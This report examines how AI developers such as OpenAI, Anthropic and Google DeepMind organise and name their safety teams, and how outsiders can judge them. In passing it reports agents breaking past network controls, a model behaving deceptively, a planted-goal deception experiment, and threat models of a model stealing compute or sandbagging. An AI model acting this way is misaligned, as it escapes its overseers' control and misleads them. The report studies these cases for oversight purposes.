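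Threat reports are similarly selective. Investigators write up a few instructive cases, while most enforcement leaves no public trace except a total.

Security work has the largest output by count but the fewest readers. According to Mathur, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, none of which would appear in a count of papers. Amodei said this was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry, so the figure partly reflects how many flaws there were and how well the software looked for them.

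### Sorting the papers by topic

Papers are the easiest output to count, and two studies have sorted them. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 and kept those relevant to preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. They sorted the remaining 80 papers, or between two and three a month across the three companies, into nine approaches.

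Delaney and colleagues also asked which approaches the companies had a commercial or reputational reason to pursue, because a lack of papers might only mean that companies were keeping their work private. They found few or no papers, and weak incentives for companies to do the work, on three topics: models deliberately trained with a flaw so that researchers can study it, safety when several AI agents interact, and systems that are safe by design. They thought these might progress slowly without outside money or effort. Anthropic has since published on the first two, with a 2025 exercise using a model that had been given a planted aim and a later finding that teams of agents can be less aligned than single agents. The study is still useful for understanding 2022 to 2024, but it is a poor guide to what the companies work on now.

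*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on a much broader sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. About one in eight (1,178) concerned safety or reliability. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, both of which mostly happen before release, while attention to problems in deployed products, such as bias, declined. The researchers also found large gaps in work on healthcare, finance, misinformation, addictive features, hallucinations and copyright.

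The counts of 80 and 1,178 papers differ because the two teams set out to count different things. Delaney and colleagues, who counted 80, left out papers on bias and everyday errors, covered fewer years, and looked at three companies and no universities. Neither total measures how much safety work gets done.

Counting papers understates the work of some functions far more than others. Interpretability researchers are expected to publish. Preparedness testers who find a workable route to a weapon should not publish the details, and a fraud investigator who explained exactly how a classifier works would help fraudsters. Product reviewers finish a case when the product changes, and they don't have to write a paper. Even alignment teams leave a good deal of their work unpublished, as Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge.

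The decline that Strauss and colleagues found may therefore mean that companies lost interest in bias and other problems of deployed products, as the closure of several ethics teams would suggest, or that they moved the work into internal reviews that produce no papers. Publication counts can't separate the two explanations. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to data on how people use deployed models, which would let them study the harms directly instead of inferring a company's effort from its publications.

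## How do companies divide the same work differently?

Someone who tests whether a model could help make a biological weapon would probably work in Preparedness at OpenAI, on the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, or in the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. The tests may be almost identical, but the tester works with different colleagues and reports worrying results to a different manager at each company.

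### The teams side by side

The table shows which teams do each kind of work at seven companies, including DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. The dates show when a company or reporter described the team, so the arrangement may have changed since. "Shared" means several teams do the work. A dash means no team has been identified, though someone at the company may still do the work.

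| Function | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta, xAI and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Shared: alignment team (May 2026), Safety Research and Pretraining Safety (June 2026), Agent Safety (September 2026) | Alignment Science (January 2026) | AGI Safety and Alignment (July 2026); Gemini Safety for current models (August 2024) | — | DeepSeek: no separate group in its staff credits (December 2024) |
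| Interpretability | Interpretability team in Safety Systems (June 2026) | Interpretability (January 2026) | Part of AGI Safety and Alignment (July 2026) | — | — |
| Preparedness | Preparedness (August 2026; status disputed) | Shared: Frontier Red Team (November 2026), subject specialists (July 2026) | AGI Safety and Alignment (August 2024) | Shared: Office of Responsible AI sets rules, specialists assess (2026) | Meta and xAI: published policies (December 2025), team not identified |
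| Red teaming | Shared; Preparedness had automated red teaming (February 2026) | Shared: Frontier Red Team (November 2026), Safeguards Research (February 2026) | Google's AI red team (2023) | AI Red Team (2025) | — |
| Trust and safety | Shared: Child Safety, Intelligence and Investigations (2026) | Safeguards (2026) | Google's trust and safety organisation (2024) | — | — |
| Responsible AI and policy | Shared; Model Policy covers model behaviour (August 2026) | Shared: Societal Impacts, Public Policy (March 2026) | Google's trust and safety organisation (2024) | Office of Responsible AI (2026) | Meta: Risk Review (2026) |
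| Security and monitoring | Shared by safety, security and research teams (August 2026) | Shared by security, monitoring and safeguards staff (2026) | Shared; AGI Safety and Alignment works on detectors (July 2026) | — | — |
| Assurance | Frontier assurances lead, with outside assessors (November 2026) | Outside reviewers in certain cases (July 2026) | — | — | — |
| Safety committees | Safety Advisory Group; Safety and Security Committee (2026) | Two named officers decide instead (July 2026) | AGI Safety Council and others (2025); later policy names none (April 2026) | Sensitive Uses team reviews high-risk products (June 2026) | — |

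OpenAI splits alignment work much more finely than Google DeepMind does. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team that tries to make models safer before post-training begins and to notice early when unsafe behaviour emerges. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes another that turns real failures into training material, measures whether the fixes work, and builds oversight that stops agents from taking harmful actions without making them useless. Google DeepMind has one large team for long-term alignment, interpretability and dangerous-capability tests. It can move people between problems easily, while OpenAI's smaller teams make it clearer who should deal with a particular failure.

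### OpenAI's merger of safety and research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, previously a vice-president of research and head of alignment. She became vice-president of research and safety, a role Stan describes as newly created. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, left the company.

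PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing a report by Wired, quotes a memo to staff from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement, he said safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

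The merger reversed an earlier division between teams. In December 2023, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, OpenAI had one team for the misuse of existing models and another, Superalignment, for future superhuman ones. OpenAI had already stopped dividing the work this way before Heidecke left. Heidecke worked on alignment and preparedness evaluations, as well as rule-based rewards, a training method that scores a model's answers against written rules. Stan counts the July change as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI put safety under a research lead.

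Chen's argument is reasonable. If safety staff first see a model two weeks before launch, they can add a filter or ask for a delay, but they can't change how the model was trained. A shared manager can bring them in months earlier. The drawback is that the same manager must now settle disputes between research and safety. The European code of practice tries to avoid this by keeping the executive who checks on risks out of research and product management. Glaese's job combines research and safety, so OpenAI needs somebody else to check on risks, such as its Safety Advisory Group or the board committee.

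Wired reported the merger on 10 July, ten days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so the merger was not a response to the break-in.

It also seems to have changed the reporting line more than the teams. OpenAI's job advertisements from July to September still listed Preparedness, Model Policy and Agent Safety under Safety Systems. The advertisements are only moderately good evidence, because they can stay online after a team has changed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness in July, which the company disputes.

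### Specialists, embedded staff and parent companies

Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* quotes Anthropic telling Parmy Olson in March 2026 that safety was "not siloed into one function". Anthropic has teams of safety specialists, so it probably meant that people on other teams, such as those who run pre-training, also work on safety.

OpenAI could describe itself in much the same way. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* lists a Preparedness job under the Data Science department, so whoever holds it may well have a manager outside safety. OpenAI's Agent Safety team works with the pre-training and post-training teams and recruits people with no background in safety. The two companies therefore differ less in practice than their descriptions suggest.

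Embedded safety staff may neglect safety when a deadline approaches, since their managers may judge them mainly on other work. Neither company mentions this drawback. Using both arrangements is sensible, as long as someone is clearly responsible for each risk.

Google does some of the safety work for its subsidiary, Google DeepMind. Google's red team attacks products built on Gemini, and its trust and safety staff enforce the rules for users. If a scammer uses Gemini to write fraudulent emails, Google can close the account, but the people who train Gemini have to change how it responds, so Google's investigators need to share their findings with them.

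Microsoft started with product reviews and computer security, and later began to cover severe risks. Its Frontier Governance Framework, as METR quotes it, grades each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, a model is rated medium if it gives an existing expert some help with a known threat. It is rated high if it gives an expert meaningful help with a new threat, or gives someone with a general science education meaningful help with a known one. For Microsoft's product teams, these grades add requirements to a review they already have to pass. This suits a company that sells many products, including some built on other developers' models, but it doesn't show who at Microsoft studies how to align a new model.

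### What Meta, xAI and DeepSeek have

Meta has a large review process, Risk Review, but it is hard to tell who handles catastrophic risks. In its separate Frontier AI Framework, Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches the critical threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk. The threshold depends on how far the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so help that people could easily get elsewhere might not count.

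Meta's policy is fairly complete on paper. It had all nine of the common elements METR looked for, such as capability thresholds, security for the model weights and conditions for halting development. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft did too. But this doesn't show that Meta has enough people to carry out its policy, and the tens of thousands of reviews Risk Review does each year are mostly about other things.

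xAI's policy had six of the nine. It lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and a timetable for testing. METR notes that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. That makes a breach of a threshold easier to recognise, but the result is only as good as the benchmark and the testers' effort. The policy also describes its thresholds and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize", which commits the company to very little.

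xAI has disclosed little else. It publishes model cards, but it did not answer Olson's questions about its safety staff or send anyone to the New York City Council's hearing. This makes the company harder to hold to account, though it doesn't prove that xAI has no safety team.

DeepSeek credited the staff behind its V3 model in December 2024 under three headings: research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. It listed no separate safety group, though people under any of the three headings could have worked on safety. METR found that twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, none of them Chinese. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, was not among them, although it had signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in May 2024.

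### Who tests for misuse?

OpenAI gives most of this work to its Preparedness team. The job advertisement *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* placed cyber risks there in June 2026, and an advertisement from February did the same for automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that get past a model's defences. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* also makes the team responsible for keeping safeguards against misuse and misalignment adequate for future threats.

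OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes a role that connects these tasks. The threat modeler works out how someone could use a model for a biological attack or a hacking campaign, and how a model might escape control. The threat modeler then checks that the tests cover those dangers and, with the biology and cyber leads, estimates how much risk would remain with the planned safeguards in place.

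Anthropic splits the same work between at least two groups. The Frontier Red Team studies what models can do in biology and cybersecurity. Safeguards Research worked on resistance to jailbreaks, automated red teaming, and monitoring for misuse and misalignment, according to media summaries described in South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* calls Safeguards Research "the group responsible for keeping AI models safe", a description that would also fit half the teams in the table. Mrinank Sharma, who led Safeguards Research, left in February 2026.

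Suppose a model knows how to make a nerve agent and a new jailbreak gets it to explain how. At OpenAI, one team could discover both facts and estimate the danger. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team might discover the first and Safeguards Research the second, and they would have to share their findings to see the whole problem. But a team that helps maintain the safeguards may judge them too generously. A separate group has less reason to do so, so Anthropic's arrangement probably provides a better check if the two groups talk to each other.

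Microsoft separates testing from repair even more clearly, with its AI Red Team finding flaws and the product team fixing them.

### Who decides how a model behaves?

Responsibility for a model's behaviour varies even more between companies, because the work depends on ethics and expert knowledge as well as training. OpenAI's Model Policy team is part of Safety Systems. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* says the team "aligns model behavior with desired human values and norms", which sounds like the work of an alignment team. The team's subjects include catastrophic risk, mental health and teenagers' safety.

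The job in that advertisement is to decide how models should answer questions about chemistry and biology. A student, a drug researcher and a poisoner may all ask how a toxin works, so a rule needs to separate useful explanation from practical help with an attack. The policy manager sorts these questions into categories, which other staff use to choose training data, write tests and set up monitoring. Using the same categories prevents a monitor from blocking answers that the trainers taught the model to give. But it also spreads mistakes, because if the policy manager leaves out a dangerous kind of question, the trainers, testers and monitors may all miss it.

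OpenAI assigns these rules and the measurement of danger to different groups, both within Safety Systems. In May 2026, it advertised a policy job on hacking, *Model Policy, Frontier Cyber Risk*. A month later, it listed its cyber-risk research job in Preparedness.

At Anthropic, Amanda Askell's work on Claude's character provides the general principles, but specialists handle some of the dangerous subjects. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) describes a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives" who would help train Claude. Despite its title, the job is closer to model training than to government affairs.

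Microsoft often writes behaviour rules for individual products instead of for the underlying model. For example, Copilot Cowork refuses to assess employees' performance, while another product built on the same model might be allowed to. A product's rules can be tailored to its users, but a developer that wants the same behaviour everywhere has to train it into the model.

### Four explanations for the differences

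A large parent company can supply functions that an independent developer has to build for itself. Google DeepMind, for example, uses Google's trust and safety organisation. Company size explains less about the difference between Meta and Microsoft. Both could afford a central responsible-AI office, but Microsoft kept one while Meta moved most of its responsible-AI team into product development and later built its reviews around compliance.

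Companies hire some specialists because of the type of product they sell. Millions of teenagers and distressed people can talk to ChatGPT, so OpenAI has staff for child safety and mental health. Microsoft sells many systems adapted for individual business customers, and its reviewers examine those case by case. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes a model's weights should put unusual effort into testing before release, because it cannot withdraw the model afterwards. DeepSeek and Meta have both published weights, but of the two, only Meta has a safety policy on METR's list. DeepSeek may still put that effort into testing in private.

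Founding purpose explains Anthropic's approach better than it explains other companies'. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that put safety first, and their early research reflected that aim. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 meeting at which Evan Hubinger planned to train a version of Claude to lie and pursue a secret goal, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The researchers would then see whether ordinary training removed the deception. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who led the meeting, warned Hubinger not to assume that the training would fail. A company interested only in its next product would have little reason to run this experiment.

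OpenAI's founders also had public-spirited aims. They started it in 2015 partly because they feared Google would control AI after buying DeepMind. Yet OpenAI has closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and mission alignment teams, while Google DeepMind's safety team has kept much the same remit since at least 2024. OpenAI's head of ethics, reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, left in August 2026 after less than a year, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. A founding purpose may influence whom a company hires first, but it evidently doesn't ensure that their teams last.

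California requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. In response, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints in which Nathan Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker than the original policy and says it has no binding rules on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, a company can meet its legal duty with a document that leaves out some of its most important voluntary promises.

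The law explains team structure less well. OpenAI and xAI are subject to the same California publication rule, but OpenAI has a detailed public structure and xAI has hardly any. Anthropic also had a frontier safety policy in 2023, before any law required one. A government can prescribe a structure directly, as China has by requiring AI ethics review committees, according to thezvi's *AI #163*. But an American developer could satisfy California's rule without creating any new group.

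American duties may also change. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. He says it would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Wiblin campaigns for more pressure on AI companies, and the bill was only a draft, but it shows that developers help to shape their own legal duties.

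None of these four factors explains OpenAI's July merger. The company did not get a new parent, a different kind of product or a new purpose that month, and no law required it to put safety under research. Chen's explanation, that faster releases had made coordination harder, is more convincing. But Google DeepMind and Anthropic also release models quickly and have not made the same change, so the merger probably depended a good deal on what OpenAI's managers preferred.

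## Why do team names mislead, and what should count as a safety function?

OpenAI's July 2026 merger apparently changed who its safety staff report to more than what they do. A company can also announce a simple reorganisation when the safety work is in fact shrinking or stopping. Outsiders mostly see the names of teams, so they need some way to tell these cases apart.

### When a team closes but the work supposedly continues

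In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, its team for controlling AI more capable than people, and, according to Fortune (2024), moved the remaining members into broader research. Less than ten days later OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, which would spend its first 90 days on the company's processes and safeguards.

Superalignment ran experiments on how to supervise a more capable model, while the committee reviews procedures. Going by their names alone, a reader would think one safety body had replaced the other. Other teams could continue the experiments, but both of Superalignment's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web.

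OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that Brundage concluded no frontier developer was ready, including OpenAI, and that he thought OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. He used "ready" to mean roughly that a developer could develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially.

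OpenAI also absorbed this team into others, but its work was harder to continue there. An alignment researcher can continue the same experiment under a new manager. Brundage's question concerned the whole company, though, and a policy researcher who joins a product group will probably work on that group's questions instead.

Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of the two groups' research, but his testimony doesn't establish how much had stopped. Some probably ended with the departures Goldman described. A company that says the work continues should be able to say who now does it, how much time they have for it, and what they have produced since.

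### A name that suggests other work

When OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, reporters disagreed about what the team had done. Platformer, which broke the news, described a seven-person team that promoted the company's mission. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) described a team that worked on making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values." The Next Web later called it the successor to Superalignment.

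Platformer's account is more convincing. Ropek's description fits OpenAI's alignment researchers, and Kolter listed an alignment team among the company's safety groups three months after Mission Alignment closed. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, became OpenAI's "chief futurist", a title that doesn't suggest he was training models. He had left the company by August.

The closure therefore probably reduced OpenAI's technical alignment research only slightly. It may still have mattered, because a company under commercial pressure can benefit from people whose job is to remind colleagues of its purpose.

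### One title, several jobs

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in late September 2026. Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026) calls him head of the safety systems transparency team in its text. Kommersant called him head of the safety department. Mint wrote that he led the Safety Systems team, but the same article listed Johannes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* calls him a "Safety Transparency Lead", which is probably closest to what he did.

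Two other people had a better claim to the title "head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) gives that title to Heidecke, who left in July, though Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) uses the narrower "head of safety systems". In August, an OpenAI spokesperson called Saachi Jain "our head of safety". A reader who took every headline literally would have thought that OpenAI had lost two heads of safety in three months and still employed a third.

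Robinson's actual job affects how much weight his criticism deserves. *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (The Indian Express) reports that he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. According to Asianet Newsable, he proposes running AI developers more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe.

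According to Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds*, he also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, but it paused training in September after an agent had already got past the network controls, which is the pattern Robinson criticised.

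Robinson had to collect evidence from many safety teams to write 12 launch reports, so he is a strong witness on how rushed the process was. He is a weaker witness on whether a particular model was too dangerous to release, because his known job was to explain such judgements to the public. The title "head of safety" wrongly suggests that he made those judgements.

### Safety work under other names

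In 2023 OpenAI stopped looking for a successor to Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety. According to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), OpenAI replaced the division with three teams called Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. OpenAI still had to deal with abusive customers, though you couldn't tell from these names. Some of that work now belongs to a team called Intelligence and Investigations, which anyone searching for "safety" in team names would miss.

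Department names cause the same problem. OpenAI lists the Preparedness data scientist job under Data Science, so a count of only the jobs under Safety Systems would miss it.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, and other outlets repeated the report before OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) added the denial to The Next Web's article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, and admitted that the outlet should have asked for comment before publishing. Engadget apologised for inaccurate information. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin's update appeared.

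OpenAI and the newspaper, as Constantin relays its account, agree about much of the arrangement. Both describe senior staff who are each responsible for a subject, such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI says these people report to Jain, and the newspaper's account does not contradict this. Constantin also writes that nobody appears to have lost a job.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether these people still form a team. The Financial Times reports that the subject leaders belong to other existing teams. OpenAI says the Preparedness team still exists, and Engadget understands that the only change was Dylan Scandinaro no longer leading it. OpenAI did not name a successor in its statement.

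Both accounts could be largely true, depending on what counts as a team. Preparedness may well have survived as a group with a shared name and purpose. But OpenAI has not shown that the group still has a head who answers for all its work and does little else. Jain oversees the subject leaders as part of a much larger job.

The other evidence is inconclusive. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development." He seems to be defending a larger change than one manager's departure, but he may have meant the wider merger of safety and research. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* places the role on the Preparedness team, which supports the denial, but it is undated.

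OpenAI had already divided the work once by April 2025. That month, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had quietly stopped leading Preparedness weeks earlier. Different teams were then focused on capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations, while the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders would serve one-year terms, handled governance. This arrangement divided the work by stage of assessment rather than by type of danger, as the 2026 one did.

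### What a divided assessment can miss

Constantin's main concern is that no single team now looks at all the risks together, which matters most for dangers that involve more than one subject. Suppose a model is good at both AI research and hacking. The self-improvement leader assumes the model has only the computing power OpenAI gives it, and concludes that it would improve slowly. The cyber leader tests whether the model can break into critical systems, but not what it would do with stolen computers. Both assessments could be correct, but nobody would have considered a model that steals computing power to improve itself.

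Leaders in a divided group may also apply different standards, with one treating a borderline result as a warning while another waits for proof. Each may expect someone else to investigate a problem that weakens the tests in every subject, such as a model's ability to underperform on purpose without anyone noticing.

OpenAI lists measurement, mitigation and coordination as Preparedness's three tasks in its job advertisement for a researcher on frontier risk mitigations. Coordination includes setting targets for safeguards by maintaining the Preparedness Framework, according to its advertisement for a threat modeler. Subject leaders can measure and reduce the dangers in their own fields, but coordination requires someone with enough time to compare their work.

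Dividing the work by subject still has advantages. When each subject has a leader, everyone knows who should act on a bad result, and the leaders can work closely with the people who train the model. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could combine the assessments. But Jain has many other duties, and the advisory group can easily miss a danger that falls between two subjects if nobody has written about it.

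GPT-6 Astra provides early evidence that the arrangement can work within one subject. OpenAI warned about the model's cyber capabilities about a week after the reported break-up. But the assessment was mainly about hacking, so it provides little evidence about how the arrangement handles dangers that span several subjects.

### A narrow definition and a broad one

People arguing about a team's closure often disagree about what counts as safety work, as well as about what happened to the team. A narrow definition of a safety function covers only work that a company would not do for commercial reasons alone, while a broad one covers any work that reduces harm.

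The best argument for the narrow definition is that a broader one can hide budget cuts. Auditing and oversight research earn little money, so they are easier to cut than work that helps sell a product. If a company counts both as safety, it can cut the research and still report that its safety staff has grown. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes a group that easily meets the narrow definition. Its job is to identify and measure misalignment risks long before they can cause harm, partly by building realistic demonstrations of how AI could go wrong.

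Isolating AI agents from the internet is a hard case for this definition. Before July 2026, a developer might have thought very strict isolation wasn't worthwhile. After the Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit, isolation made commercial sense for a company hoping to go public. The work had also become more urgent, yet under the narrow definition, an engineer who builds sandboxes might have stopped doing safety work that year.

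The broad definition avoids this problem because it ignores motives. A fraud investigator can protect someone's savings whether the company is acting from conscience or to protect its reputation. The definition also includes people a list of safety teams would leave out, such as the engineers who ran the internal service that OpenAI's agents exploited.

But the broad definition can include almost everyone. In the advertisement for its Pretraining Safety team, OpenAI describes part of the team's goal as building "safer, more capable base models". A more capable model usually makes fewer mistakes, which can reduce harm. Anyone who improves the model could therefore claim to work on safety, even if the same improvement makes it better at hacking.

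### When safety scores measure capability

Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues studied this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. They took dozens of language models' results on general tests, such as mathematics and reasoning, and combined them into one score for each model:

capability score = w₁ × result on test 1 + w₂ × result on test 2 + …

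They chose the weights with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of results that captures the most variation between models. They then measured each safety benchmark's correlation with the resulting score. If the correlation is near 1, a developer can raise the safety score just by building a more capable model.

Several popular benchmarks had this problem, including ones for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics. Scores on sycophancy benchmarks did not improve with capability in the same way. On measures of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, safety worsened with capability because more capable models knew more. The paper proposed that safety researchers pursue goals that measurements can distinguish from general capability.

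This rule works well for choosing benchmarks but is less reliable for deciding which teams do safety work. A correlation across models doesn't show what caused the improvement. The developers with the most computing power may also put the most effort into training models to be honest, so honesty could look like a by-product of scale when it took separate work. Even if later models will make fewer harmful mistakes anyway, the mistakes of current models can still harm the people who use them.

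The paper's correlations also come from much older models, and the relationship can change. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing tasks than its predecessor but also behaved more deceptively, so OpenAI could not count on general progress to make it honest.

Work is a safety function if someone has the job of reducing a particular harm and is accountable for the result. This test is more useful for classifying work than asking whether the work is profitable or happens to reduce harm. Under it, Pretraining Safety's search for early signs of unsafe behaviour counts, but making base models more capable does not. OpenAI's Agent Safety team also counts because its mission is to make severe unintended outcomes less likely, even though customers want its results too. The narrow definition is still the better guide to how much profit a company will give up for safety.

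### A test for outsiders

An outsider can apply this rule to any team by ignoring its name and asking five questions:

- **Risk:** Which harm does the team have to reduce?
- **Object:** Does it study a model, a product, its users or the company?
- **Output:** What does it produce, and who uses it?
- **Staff:** What training do its members have, and how much time do they spend on this work?
- **Say in decisions:** What can its findings stop or change?

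The risk and the output show whether the team does safety work, and the object helps identify which kind. The team's staff and its say in decisions show how much it can achieve. Job advertisements, system cards and court testimony can provide many of the answers, though advertisements describe what a company wants from a team, which may be more than the team does. Each answer needs a date, and writing "unknown" is better than guessing from the name.

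The table applies the test to two OpenAI teams.

| Question | Mission Alignment, until February 2026 | Preparedness, as described in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | No specific harm identified; promoted the aim that AGI should benefit everyone | Severe harm from biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and from AI self-improvement |
| Object | Probably the company and its mission | Models and their safeguards |
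| Output | Unknown | Capability assessments, targets for safeguards, the Preparedness Framework |
| Staff | Seven people; training unknown | Researchers, threat modelers and data scientists; number unknown |
| Say in decisions | None known | Findings can trigger safeguards; OpenAI's leadership decides on releases |

Despite its name, Mission Alignment does not qualify as a safety function on this evidence. That could change if a published record showed, for example, that it had persuaded managers to drop a harmful product. Preparedness clearly qualifies, though its name doesn't mention safety.

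The test also helps with the August dispute. If separate subject leaders have replaced the team, the risks, the objects and most of the staff may be unchanged. The output is more likely to have changed, because it is unclear who now compares the assessments and sets targets for safeguards across all three subjects. A reporter would learn more by asking OpenAI who does this now than by asking whether the team still exists.
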